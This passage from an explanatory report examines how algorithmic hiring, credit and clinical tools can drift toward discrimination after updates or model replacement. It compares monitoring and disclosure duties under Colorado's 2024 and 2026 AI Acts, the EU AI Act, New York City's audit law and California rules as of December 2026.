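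The update caught more of the admitted patients overall. But among those who had no laboratory results yet, it caught 4.2%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. The figures at a second hospital were 4.9% and 22.6%. Because the list has a fixed length, patients whose test results raised their scores pushed others off it. The loss appeared in every race, age and sex group the researchers checked. Using separate cut-offs for patients with and without results reversed most or all of the loss, with almost no downside.

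The groups in that study are not protected groups, but an employer could easily have the same problem with groups that are. Suppose the developer adds the score from an optional online skills test, and older applicants are less likely to take it. Older applicants could then rank lower than before, even though the tool doesn't use age and the new version is more accurate on average.

Routine retraining carries risks too. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, 2026) studied clinical models whose input variables stayed the same. According to Siddappa and colleagues' summary, repeated retraining changed predictions more for some social and demographic groups than for others, and this difference might not be visible in overall performance figures.

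An update meant to reduce a gap between groups may also widen it. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a standard correction that sets a different cut-off for each group. The correction reduced the difference in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases where that difference began above 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 5 points. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to measure again after any correction.

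It is difficult to measure how much an update changes the gap between groups. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which an update widens the gap from 0 to 5 points. In an audit with 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other, chance alone makes the old model appear to have a gap of about 2 points on average, so the audit tends to show an increase of only 3 points. A gap can also shrink because the better-treated group now fares worse, so Ceross and Zhu recommend reporting each group's results separately.

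### When the underlying language model changes

Many newer screening tools send each résumé to a large language model that another company supplies. The employer may be two steps removed from the company that decides when the model changes.

Hiring biases differ a great deal between versions of language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of fictitious applicants for real job advertisements, identical except for names suggesting that one was Black and the other White. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced White applicants more often, by 2.12 percentage points over 24,024 pairs. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. The 2023 model also favoured men over women by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women.

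If a developer tested a screening product on the 2023 model and then moved it to a newer one, the old results would lead the developer to look for disadvantage in the wrong group. The gaps are much smaller than those in the résumé example, but when one group passes at 20%, a gap of 2 percentage points (20% against 18%) already lowers the impact ratio to 0.90.

An earlier comparison doesn't fully agree. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) tested how 12 model versions scored the match between résumés and jobs, and found no clear racial or gender bias in GPT-3.5-turbo. Its statistical method sets weak effects to exactly zero, which may be why a gap of about 2 points does not appear. Like Gao and colleagues, it found that newer models often behave differently from older ones, and it also found that they are not always better. Bias based on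 the college an applicant attended affected 20% of occupations in Meta's Llama 3 and 40% in Llama 3.1. The college categories included women's colleges and historically Black colleges, so this bias can disadvantage a protected group even if the model ignores names.

The wording and format of an audit can also change its result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. A comparison between two versions of a system is therefore informative only if the tester keeps the questions and their order the same.

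Facchini found that results can change even when the model's name stays the same. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model had to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and the founder's name and university varied while the pitch stayed the same. The overall pattern of bias differed significantly between the two dates. In 2025, founders with French names received larger investments than those with White American names, by 0.30 standard deviations, but this advantage had disappeared a year later.

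The evidence for this change is weaker than it first appears, because only the combined pattern remains significant under the study's strictest test. None of the individual differences does, including the one for French names. Facchini also can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or only the way it runs. The distinction matters little to a deployer, since either way the old audit no longer describes the system's answers.

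Model replacement is a more certain problem than silent change. By September 2026, suppliers had retired two of the four models Facchini audited in 2025 and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one of the newer models to its successor. The suppliers promise between zero and six months' notice of such changes in their documents, so a model can easily be replaced or withdrawn before the next annual audit.

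Some biases persisted when models were replaced, but their size and form changed. Founders with women's names received more money in all 16 of Facchini's test runs, by 0.07 to 0.54 standard deviations. DeepSeek's older model gave graduates of elite universities much larger sums than other founders it funded. Its successor mostly evened out the sums but refused other founders far more often, and the gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Tracking only the sums would have shown a large improvement and missed the wider gap in funding rates.

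### Feedback from past decisions

A system's decisions can also change the people and data it later works with. In a well-known early analysis, Lydia Liu and colleagues (2018) modelled the delayed impact of fair lending rules. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that alter what they predict, summarises their finding that a rule meant to help a disadvantaged group can harm it in the long term.

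A bank can approve equal shares of applicants from two groups and still lower one group's credit scores over time. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 0.8 × 75 − 0.2 × 150 = 30 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 15. Suppose also that a rule requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. If the bank had been rejecting people in the poorer group with an 80% chance of repaying, the rule will raise that group's average score. If it had already approved all of those people, it must also lend to people with a 60% chance. The group's average score then falls, and fewer of its members will qualify next time. Approval rates would be equal at the start in both cases, so the bank would have to follow borrowers' scores over time to tell the difference.

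Later theory has extended the idea beyond credit scores. The survey cites Mishler and Dalmasso, who found that a model trained to be fair can become unfair once people respond to its predictions. It also cites Jin and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion and proposed an algorithm to preserve fairness across successive deployments. Zezulka and Genin have studied the conditions under which a model stays fair. Most of this work is mathematics and simulation, and there is much less evidence on how strong these effects are in real lending or hiring.

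University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation in which doctors acted on a model's predictions. When doctors successfully treat a high-risk patient, the record shows a patient with alarming signs who did well, and the next model may learn that those signs are harmless. In the simulation, such changes often made that model and others less accurate. The study did not examine gaps between groups, but if doctors act on the warnings more often for one group, that group's records will become misleading faster.

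Hiring data can carry past decisions forward in the same way. Iso and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned. It had learned from the company's earlier hiring, which reflected male dominance in some technical jobs, and it penalised résumés containing the word "women". A deployed tool's own results can also become training data. In the earlier example, recruiters interviewed 100 of 1,000 male applicants and 64 of 1,000 female applicants. If the developer retrains the tool using the interviewed applicants as examples of good candidates, 61% of those examples will be men, although half the applicants were women. The next version may then pass even fewer women.

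## Who is legally required to monitor?

The employer in the résumé example will learn that its impact ratio has fallen to 0.80 only if somebody keeps measuring it. As of December 2026, few laws require anyone to do so. Colorado passed a broad monitoring duty in 2024 but never enforced it before replacing it with a narrower law. The European Union has enacted duties for developers and deployers but postponed them until December 2027. New York City requires an annual audit of hiring tools, and Colorado requires insurers to test their models. Elsewhere in the United States, a deployer's main legal reason to monitor is the risk of a discrimination claim.

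### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's 2024 Act required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that met the Act's specific requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption.

Several of those requirements concerned monitoring. A deployer had to run and update a risk-management programme for as long as it used the system. It had to review each high-risk system for algorithmic discrimination at least once a year. It also had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. The assessment had to describe the deployer's post-deployment monitoring and the metrics it used.

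The Act also required developers and deployers to report discrimination. If the employer found that the tool was unlawfully rejecting women and sent the developer a credible report, the developer had to disclose the risk within 90 days to the attorney general and every other deployer it knew of. The same deadline applied if the developer discovered the problem through its own testing. A deployer that discovered discrimination also had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. Other employers using the same tool could therefore have learned of a problem through one employer's monitoring. Few of them would have had enough applicants to notice it quickly themselves.

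The Act did not specify a fairness measure, a threshold or a minimum number of cases. An employer with a ratio of 0.80 would have had to decide for itself whether the Act required a report.

### The lawsuit and its two objections to monitoring

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with stated reservations, and in August 2025 the legislature moved its starting date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok language model, asked a federal court to block the Act. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) includes claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, but the claim most relevant to monitoring is that the Act was unconstitutionally vague.

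A law is too vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it requires, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. xAI argued that the Act left "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" undefined. It asked when discrimination becomes "reasonably likely" enough to start the 90-day period, and whether a single consumer's complaint would be a "credible report". It also objected that the attorney general would both write the rules that settled these questions and have sole power to enforce them, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

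This argument is weaker against "reasonable care", which courts have long applied in negligence cases, and against the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered only treatment or impact that was already unlawful. It is stronger against the reporting trigger. A developer that receives a spreadsheet showing pass rates of 20% and 16% has evidence of a gap but doesn't know whether the employer can justify it, and the Act did not specify how much the developer had to find out before reporting. Rules could have supplied that detail. The court has not ruled on the claim.

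The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April 2026. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the Department objected that deployers had to monitor real-world outputs and take corrective action "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". It argued that outputs inevitably include disparities, so deployers who feared liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared.

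Employers do face that pressure, and one could close the gap by favouring women, which would be disparate treatment. But measuring a gap doesn't commit an employer to this remedy. It could also find that the tool marks down applicants for breaks in employment, check whether those breaks are relevant to the job, and drop the criterion for everyone if they aren't. The Department's objection is strongest against a law that penalises the gap itself. The Colorado Act penalised a lack of reasonable care, though a cautious employer might not have relied on that distinction.

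### What replaced it

Governor Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old duties were due to start. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. It focuses on telling people when an automated system has contributed to a decision against them.

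The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals the old text only from 1 January 2027. Read literally, the bill left the 2024 duties on the statute book for the second half of 2026. This made no practical difference, because only the attorney general could enforce them and a court order prevented him from doing so. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the 2024 Act as "never implemented".

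The new Act applies to automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A tool that rejects résumés before a recruiter sees them clearly meets this test. The two Acts differ most in what they require next:

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
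| General duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Checking for discrimination in use | At least once a year | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial modifications | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice to the person affected | Before the decision, and after an adverse one | Before the decision, and within 30 days after an adverse one |
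| Human review of an adverse decision | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

The only remaining provision on monitoring requires developers to give deployers instructions for it, where applicable. No provision requires deployers to monitor.

The new rights help individuals more than they help anyone detect a pattern of discrimination. A woman rejected by the tool will learn that it played a part in the decision, and she can ask a person to reconsider. She won't learn that the tool passes 16% of women and 20% of men. If reviewers often reverse the tool's decisions about women, that will warn the employer of a possible problem, but the evidence will cover only applicants who asked for a review.

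In October 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined two other consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, in urging stronger rules under the new Act, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing. But rules can't fully restore what the legislature removed, because the attorney general may "implement and clarify" the Act, and it would be hard to call a new annual discrimination review a clarification.

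### Liability under the 2026 Act

The liability section of Colorado's new Act gives developers and deployers a reason to monitor. Both may be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws for a decision that a system covered by the Act materially influenced, and the court must determine each one's share of the fault.

Suppose rejected applicants win $500,000. The court finds that the developer built in an unjustified penalty for employment gaps, and that the employer increased the harm by using a strict cut-off that it never checked. If the court assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the employer, their shares are $350,000 and $150,000.

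If a supplier's contract makes the customer pay for any discrimination claim, the Act voids that clause to the extent that it protects either company from liability for its own acts or omissions. In the example, the developer could not use the contract to pass its $350,000 share on to the employer. Both companies can still insure themselves against claims.

The developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the employer uses the résumé tool to choose trainee managers, as in the earlier example, the employer bears the risk alone, provided the developer has met its documentation duties. The developer may then also enforce an indemnity clause.

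The Act does not define relative fault, so it is uncertain how monitoring would affect an employer's share. An employer that measured its results every month, noticed the fall to 0.80 and asked the developer to explain it should look more careful than one that never checked. But the same records would count against an employer that saw the fall and did nothing. A deployer is therefore safest if it decides how to respond to a bad result before it starts collecting results. Complying with the Act's notice and record-keeping duties is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

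The Act treats insurers subject to Colorado's separate insurance law as compliant in their insurance business, and it exempts most healthcare organisations covered by federal health-privacy law. Neither provision extends to employment, so a hospital that screens job applicants with the résumé tool has the same duties as any other employer.

### Can Colorado enforce the new Act?

As far as public reports show, Colorado's attorney general had not announced final rules by early December 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first draft to 11 August and confirms that the office must adopt rules before 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set the hearing for 26 October, about two months before that deadline.

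Businesses have asked for more time. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports objections from technology, banking and other industry groups. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The revised draft of 6 October kept the January date. In a covering letter, the attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind the office later.

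The Act's effective-date clause does not make the 1 January 2027 date conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, although Davis Polk describes it as conditional. A deployer should therefore assume that its duties begin on that date even if the rules are late.

The court order in xAI's case is a much bigger obstacle to enforcement. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge granted a request to pause the case, which the parties supported because new legislation was likely. The order, reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, bars the attorney general from starting enforcement, or even an investigation, under the 2024 Act or any law that replaced it in the same legislative session, as the 2026 Act did.

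The ban covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of rules to make that request. If the attorney general adopts the rules on 30 December 2026, xAI files on 27 January 2027, and the court rules on 1 June, the attorney general could act only on violations from 16 June onwards. As of 16 November, the docket showed no such request, which is consistent with the rules not yet being final.

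The order protects conduct during the pause even after the pause ends, so it is more than a delay. Its wording is not limited to xAI, so other companies can presumably rely on it too. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) stresses that the court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The order also does not change existing discrimination law, so a rejected applicant can still sue.

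Once the order lapses, enforcement will probably be modest at first. Until 2030, the attorney general usually has to give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 and assumed it would need less than one additional half-time employee. A new attorney general will also make the enforcement decisions. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold, now Colorado's secretary of state, won the November election for the office.

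### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides monitoring between the provider (the developer) and the deployer. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

Article 72 requires the provider to set up a post-market monitoring system that actively and systematically collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use this data to check that the system continues to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include examining data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and limiting feedback loops in systems that keep learning. The provider depends on its customers for much of the performance data.

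Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use and to pass relevant information back to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. A deployer that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

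The reference to the instructions is the weak point, because the Act itself does not specify a fairness measure or how often anyone must calculate it. The employer has a clear duty to compare pass rates for men and women every month if the résumé tool's instructions require it. But if the instructions cover only crashes and error messages, the employer could argue that it has met the duty without ever calculating an impact ratio.

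Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the laws against discrimination. The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the authorities. These deadlines are far shorter than Colorado's 90 days, but they suit a sudden failure better than slow drift, because it is hard to say on which day a ratio that slides from 0.88 to 0.80 over a year became an incident.

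Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer that buys a résumé screener generally has no such duty.

#### When the European duties begin

The duties for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, largely because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. It wanted the duties to start once those standards were complete, with a final deadline. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states instead agreed in May 2026 on fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed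 uses, including hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The postponement applies to the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains Article 26 but not Articles 72 and 73. The most natural reading is that all three still start to apply together, because Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems and the rules defining those systems are also postponed.

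The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If an employer buys the résumé tool in 2026 and its design never changes significantly, the employer could keep using it outside these rules. This exception gives developers a reason not to redesign an old model, even if its results drift.

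The provider must monitor the system under a written plan. The 2024 text required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan by 2 February 2026, but the Commission's Omnibus proposal would replace the template with guidance. Without a binding template, each provider has to decide which data to request from deployers, how often, and whether to break the results down by group.

### New York City, California and Colorado's insurers

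New York City has the most specific duty now in force. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, and other laws determine whether a tool's results amount to unlawful discrimination.

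The audit method can understate the gap at the score cutoff an employer actually uses. If a tool selects or rejects applicants, the auditor compares selection rates. If it only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply and their scores follow the bell curves described earlier, with the women's average 0.15 standard deviations lower. About 53% of men and 47% of women then score above the median, a ratio of 0.89. If an employer instead sets a cutoff that 20% of men pass, about 16% of women pass, a ratio of 0.80. The audit can also pool data from several employers, so the published figure may not describe any one of them.

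California imposes no general duty to monitor hiring tools for discrimination, but its employment rules give employers a reason to do so. Since October 2025, the state's civil rights regulations have expressly applied discrimination law to automated employment decisions. Evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim. A court may consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded, so an employer that tested once in 2025 and ignored the result would get little help from it.

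California's privacy rules on automated decisions begin to apply on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new Act. According to Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of the two, California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, including annual revenue of about $28 million, and only systems that make significant decisions without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The résumé tool would probably qualify as automated for the people it rejects, because no recruiter looks at their applications.

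Such a business generally has to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer. An exception applies to a tool that an employer uses solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception needs evidence that both conditions are still true, which gives it a practical reason to monitor. The privacy rules also require a risk assessment for these systems, which the business must review at least every three years and update after a material change.

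Colorado regulates insurers more strictly than employers. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state's insurance regulation requires them to run a governance programme that includes testing for unfair discrimination and ongoing monitoring that accounts for model drift, and to report regularly to the insurance division. The regulation has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in 2025. A 2023 draft rule would also require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from proxies such as names and addresses, then test approvals and premiums for racial gaps.

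The Colorado General Assembly left this regime in place when it repealed the general Act. The state therefore still accepts that a regulator can require this kind of monitoring, at least in an industry where companies, unlike smaller employers and landlords, already employ actuaries and report to a specialist supervisor.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

No general federal law requires American companies to monitor AI systems for discrimination. For decades, the threat of disparate-impact claims gave them a strong reason to do so anyway. Since 2025 the federal government has weakened that threat considerably.

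In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations to the extent they impose disparate-impact liability. The EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion and the EEOC's decision to rescind the four-fifths rule followed in 2026.

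The administration has also opposed state AI laws, and an executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* quotes the order's warning that Colorado's 2024 Act might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid differences between groups. In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported a federal proposal that still singled out the Act after its repeal, and Arnold & Porter reported that the Federal Trade Commission did not consider the narrower replacement sufficient.

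Rejected applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII in court after the EEOC closes their complaints. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that applicants over 40 could pursue an age-discrimination claim collectively against a supplier of hiring software. State agencies can also enforce state law.

The retreat changes who is likely to find a problem. A federal agency can demand an employer's records and calculate pass rates across thousands of applicants, but an individual sees only one rejection and usually has to sue to get the rest of the data. Investigators are now less likely to uncover a gap that an employer failed to measure, though private claims remain possible for years after the decisions. An employer deciding whether to monitor has to weigh those later claims against the cost of monitoring and the possibility that its results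 will become evidence.

### The duties and their dates

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Who must act | What they must do, and how often | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Developers and deployers | Use reasonable care; deployers to review systems and assess impact every year; report discrimination within 90 days | Replaced; never enforced |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Developers and deployers | Inform deployers and affected people; no duty to monitor for discrimination | 1 January 2027; court order currently bars enforcement by the attorney general |
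| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers (developers) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and other listed uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | Monitor according to the provider's instructions; report risks and suspend use | 2 December 2027 for the same uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers, with information from deployers | Report serious incidents, generally within 15 days | In practice, with Articles 26 and 72 |
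| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary | In force; enforced since July 2023 |
| California employment rules | Employers | No express duty to test; testing counts as evidence in a discrimination claim | In force since October 2025 |
| California privacy rules | Larger businesses | Give notice, and an opt-out or appeal unless an exception applies; review risk assessments at least every three years | Automated-decision duties from 1 January 2027 |
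| Colorado insurance regulation | Life, car and health insurers | Test for unfair discrimination, monitor for drift and report to the state | Life insurers since 2023; car and health insurers since 2025 |
| Title VII (federal) | Employers | No express duty to monitor; private disparate-impact claims remain possible | In force; federal agencies have largely withdrawn from enforcing disparate impact |

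## What must the developer tell the deployer?

The employer in the résumé example can calculate its own impact ratio of 0.80. To judge whether the tool has got worse since the developer tested it, the employer also needs facts that only the developer has, such as the cut-off used in the test and the number of résumés used to calculate the 0.88. Colorado and the European Union both require developers to hand over documents, but neither lists everything a monitor needs.

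Colorado's 2024 Act came closest to specifying what a developer must provide for monitoring. Its list of developer documents ended with "any additional documentation that is reasonably necessary" to help the deployer understand the system's outputs and monitor it for risks of algorithmic discrimination. The state never enforced the Act, so nobody has had to decide what would satisfy this item. A workable test is whether one of the deployer's employees could use the developer's documents and the deployer's own records to repeat the developer's calculation on live applicants and tell whether the result has changed.

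### What the laws require

The table compares the two Colorado Acts, the August text of the attorney general's draft rules, and Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which sets out what a provider's instructions for use must contain.

| | Colorado's 2024 Act (replaced) | Colorado's 2026 Act | Colorado's draft rules, August 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Foreseeable uses and known harmful ones | Intended uses and known harmful ones | Types of decision the tool is and is not meant for | Intended purpose |
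| Meaning of the output | Intended outputs, plus whatever the deployer needs to understand them | No separate item | Main factors behind an output, "as appropriate" | Information for interpreting the output, where applicable |
| Testing | How the developer evaluated performance and efforts to reduce discrimination | No item | No item | Accuracy and its metrics; performance for specific groups, when appropriate |
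| Data | Summary of training data; checks for possible bias | Categories of training data, as far as known | The same in meaningful detail, plus the categories of data the tool needs | Input specifications, or relevant facts about training and test data, when appropriate |
| Risks | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known | Known, in terms that create accurate expectations | Known or foreseeable |
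| Monitoring | How a person should monitor the system, plus the catch-all item | Instructions, where applicable | Methods, including analysis of aggregate data, "as appropriate" | Human oversight, maintenance and use of logs |
| Changes | No general duty to notify deployers | Notice within a reasonable time | Nothing further | Changes the provider planned in advance |
| Withheld information | No duty to tell the deployer | Duty to tell the deployer | Duty to give the legal ground and, for trade secrets, a substitute | No trade-secret exception in the article |

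None of the four lists mentions cut-offs, the number of people in the test or the uncertainty of the results.

The most important disclosure item in Colorado's 2024 Act that the 2026 Act drops is the one on testing. The 2026 Act also covers only "known" risks, while the 2024 Act covered reasonably foreseeable ones as well. A developer that never compares men's and women's results may have no known risk to disclose, so the narrower wording gives it a reason not to make the comparison. In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law asked whether the rules should require developers to disclose any testing, with the method and results, or state that they did none. A statement that no testing was done would at least let a buyer know that no baseline exists.

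The draft published with that notice, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, contains neither option. The accompanying *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* still lists testing among the subjects of Rule 5, the rule on developers' documents. Perhaps the drafters meant to include testing, or were leaving room to add it in a later version.

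Rule 5's wording is also weaker on monitoring than on other subjects. A developer "must" describe the decisions that the tool is and isn't meant for, but only "should" specify methods of monitoring. The rule mentions collecting and analysing aggregate data, which an employer needs to do to compare pass rates, but it doesn't mention groups or suggest a measure. A developer could therefore follow it by advising the employer to count the résumés the tool processes each week.

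The attorney general's office revised the draft on 6 October, so the final wording of Rule 5 may differ from the August text. One October change affects which deployers receive documents. The 2026 Act covers only tools that materially influence a decision, and the office had proposed two tests for this. According to Crenshaw, it chose the test under which an output can be too minor to count if other factors played a significantly larger role. The résumé tool still qualifies because it rejects people before a recruiter sees them. A tool that adds a score to applications that recruiters read in full might not qualify, and its developer would then have no duties to the employer under this part of the Act.

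The European list is stronger on group results, though the phrase "when appropriate" leaves the provider some discretion. The provider must also prepare a much fuller technical file for the authorities, with signed test reports and the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. Deployers have no general right to see that file, so a European employer may have to ask its supplier for figures the supplier already has.

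The Colorado lists largely do not apply to organisations that build tools only for themselves. The 2024 Act did not require a developer to write these documents for a system that only it used, and the 2026 Act does not count an organisation as a developer of tools it builds for internal purposes. In-house teams still need the information. Amsterdam, for example, built and used its own welfare model but could not reproduce all of its earlier results exactly.

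### What the deployer can't do without each item

An employer needs to know whether a score is a probability or a rank, because it can't check calibration otherwise. If a score of 70 is a probability, it means that 70 of every 100 applicants with that score can do the job. The employer can check this against the people it hires, separately for men and women. If the score is a rank, it means that the applicant did better than 70% of the others. A cut-off of 70 then passes 30% of applicants however good or bad they are, so a steady overall pass rate is no evidence that the tool still works. The employer also needs to know which kinds of applicants the score is valid for, because a test on warehouse and office applicants is poor evidence of what a 70 means for a nurse.

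The cut-offs used in the test matter because a result is a baseline only for the cut-off that produced it. In the bell-curve example, the same tool had a ratio of 0.88 at the developer's cut-off and 0.80 at the employer's stricter one. An employer with only the first figure would suspect that the tool had deteriorated. With both figures, it would see that the tool was performing as it did in the test, and it could have known before buying that its cut-off would put the ratio right at the four-fifths mark.

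The developer must give counts as well as percentages for each group. If its 50% and 44% came from 100 men and 100 women, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.65 to 1.18. With 2,000 of each, it is 0.82 to 0.94. If the employer uses the same cut-off, a live ratio of 0.80 would be unremarkable given the first interval but worth investigating given the second. The employer's own ratio is also uncertain, and the counts let the employer account for both uncertainties.

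The document should describe the people in the test so the deployer can tell whether it has a baseline for each group. If the test included nobody over 60, the employer could use its own results from the first three months as the baseline for older applicants. But if the tool was already treating them unfairly, the employer would record that treatment as normal. The document should also explain how the developer determined each person's group. If the developer guessed sex from first names and the employer asks applicants directly, the two sets of figures may differ for that reason alone.

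Missing inputs can create a gap between groups that looks like bias in how a tool assesses people. Suppose a hiring tool passes 20% of résumés that include employment dates and rejects every résumé that lacks them. If 10% of men's résumés and 20% of women's lack dates, the tool passes 18% of men and 16% of women, a ratio of 0.89. An employer that doesn't know about the rule could spend months looking for bias in how the tool assesses skills, when it could be counting missing dates by sex every month and asking applicants to supply them.

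A deployer can use a list of known failure cases to decide what to check. Suppose the tool misreads résumés with foreign qualifications, which make up 1% of applications. If they are equally common among rejections, a reviewer who checks 50 rejected résumés at random has roughly a 60% chance of seeing none with foreign qualifications. If the reviewer knows about the problem, they can pull out all of these résumés instead. If most of these applicants belong to a few national-origin groups, the targeted check may reveal discrimination too small to show up in the overall ratio.

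The developer is also well placed to suggest measures, checking intervals and alarm limits, because it may have results from many customers and can see how much those results normally vary. This advice matters particularly in Europe, where deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. But developers have a reason to recommend loose limits for their own products, so a deployer should treat the suggested limits as a starting point.

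Finally, a deployer needs version numbers and notice of each change so it can separate results from before and after an update. Colorado's 2026 Act improves on its predecessor here by requiring developers to notify each deployer of "material updates", which include changes to model parameters and default settings that are likely to materially affect the tool's outputs or performance. Public release notes are enough if the developer also tells each deployer directly that it has published them. The developer must keep version identifiers, changelogs and update notices for at least three years.

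The developer must give notice "within a reasonable time", which may be after the update. If an employer receives 500 applications a week and learns of a new version three weeks late, that version will have screened 1,500 people before the employer knows to check it. The duty also depends on what the developer knows or reasonably should know. A developer that tests only overall accuracy before a release might miss that an update lowers women's pass rate and class it as routine.

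### A specimen for the résumé-screening tool

The two invented documents below use the same headings. The figures in the right-hand column match the résumé example.

| Heading | Vague version | Version that supports monitoring |
|---|---|---|
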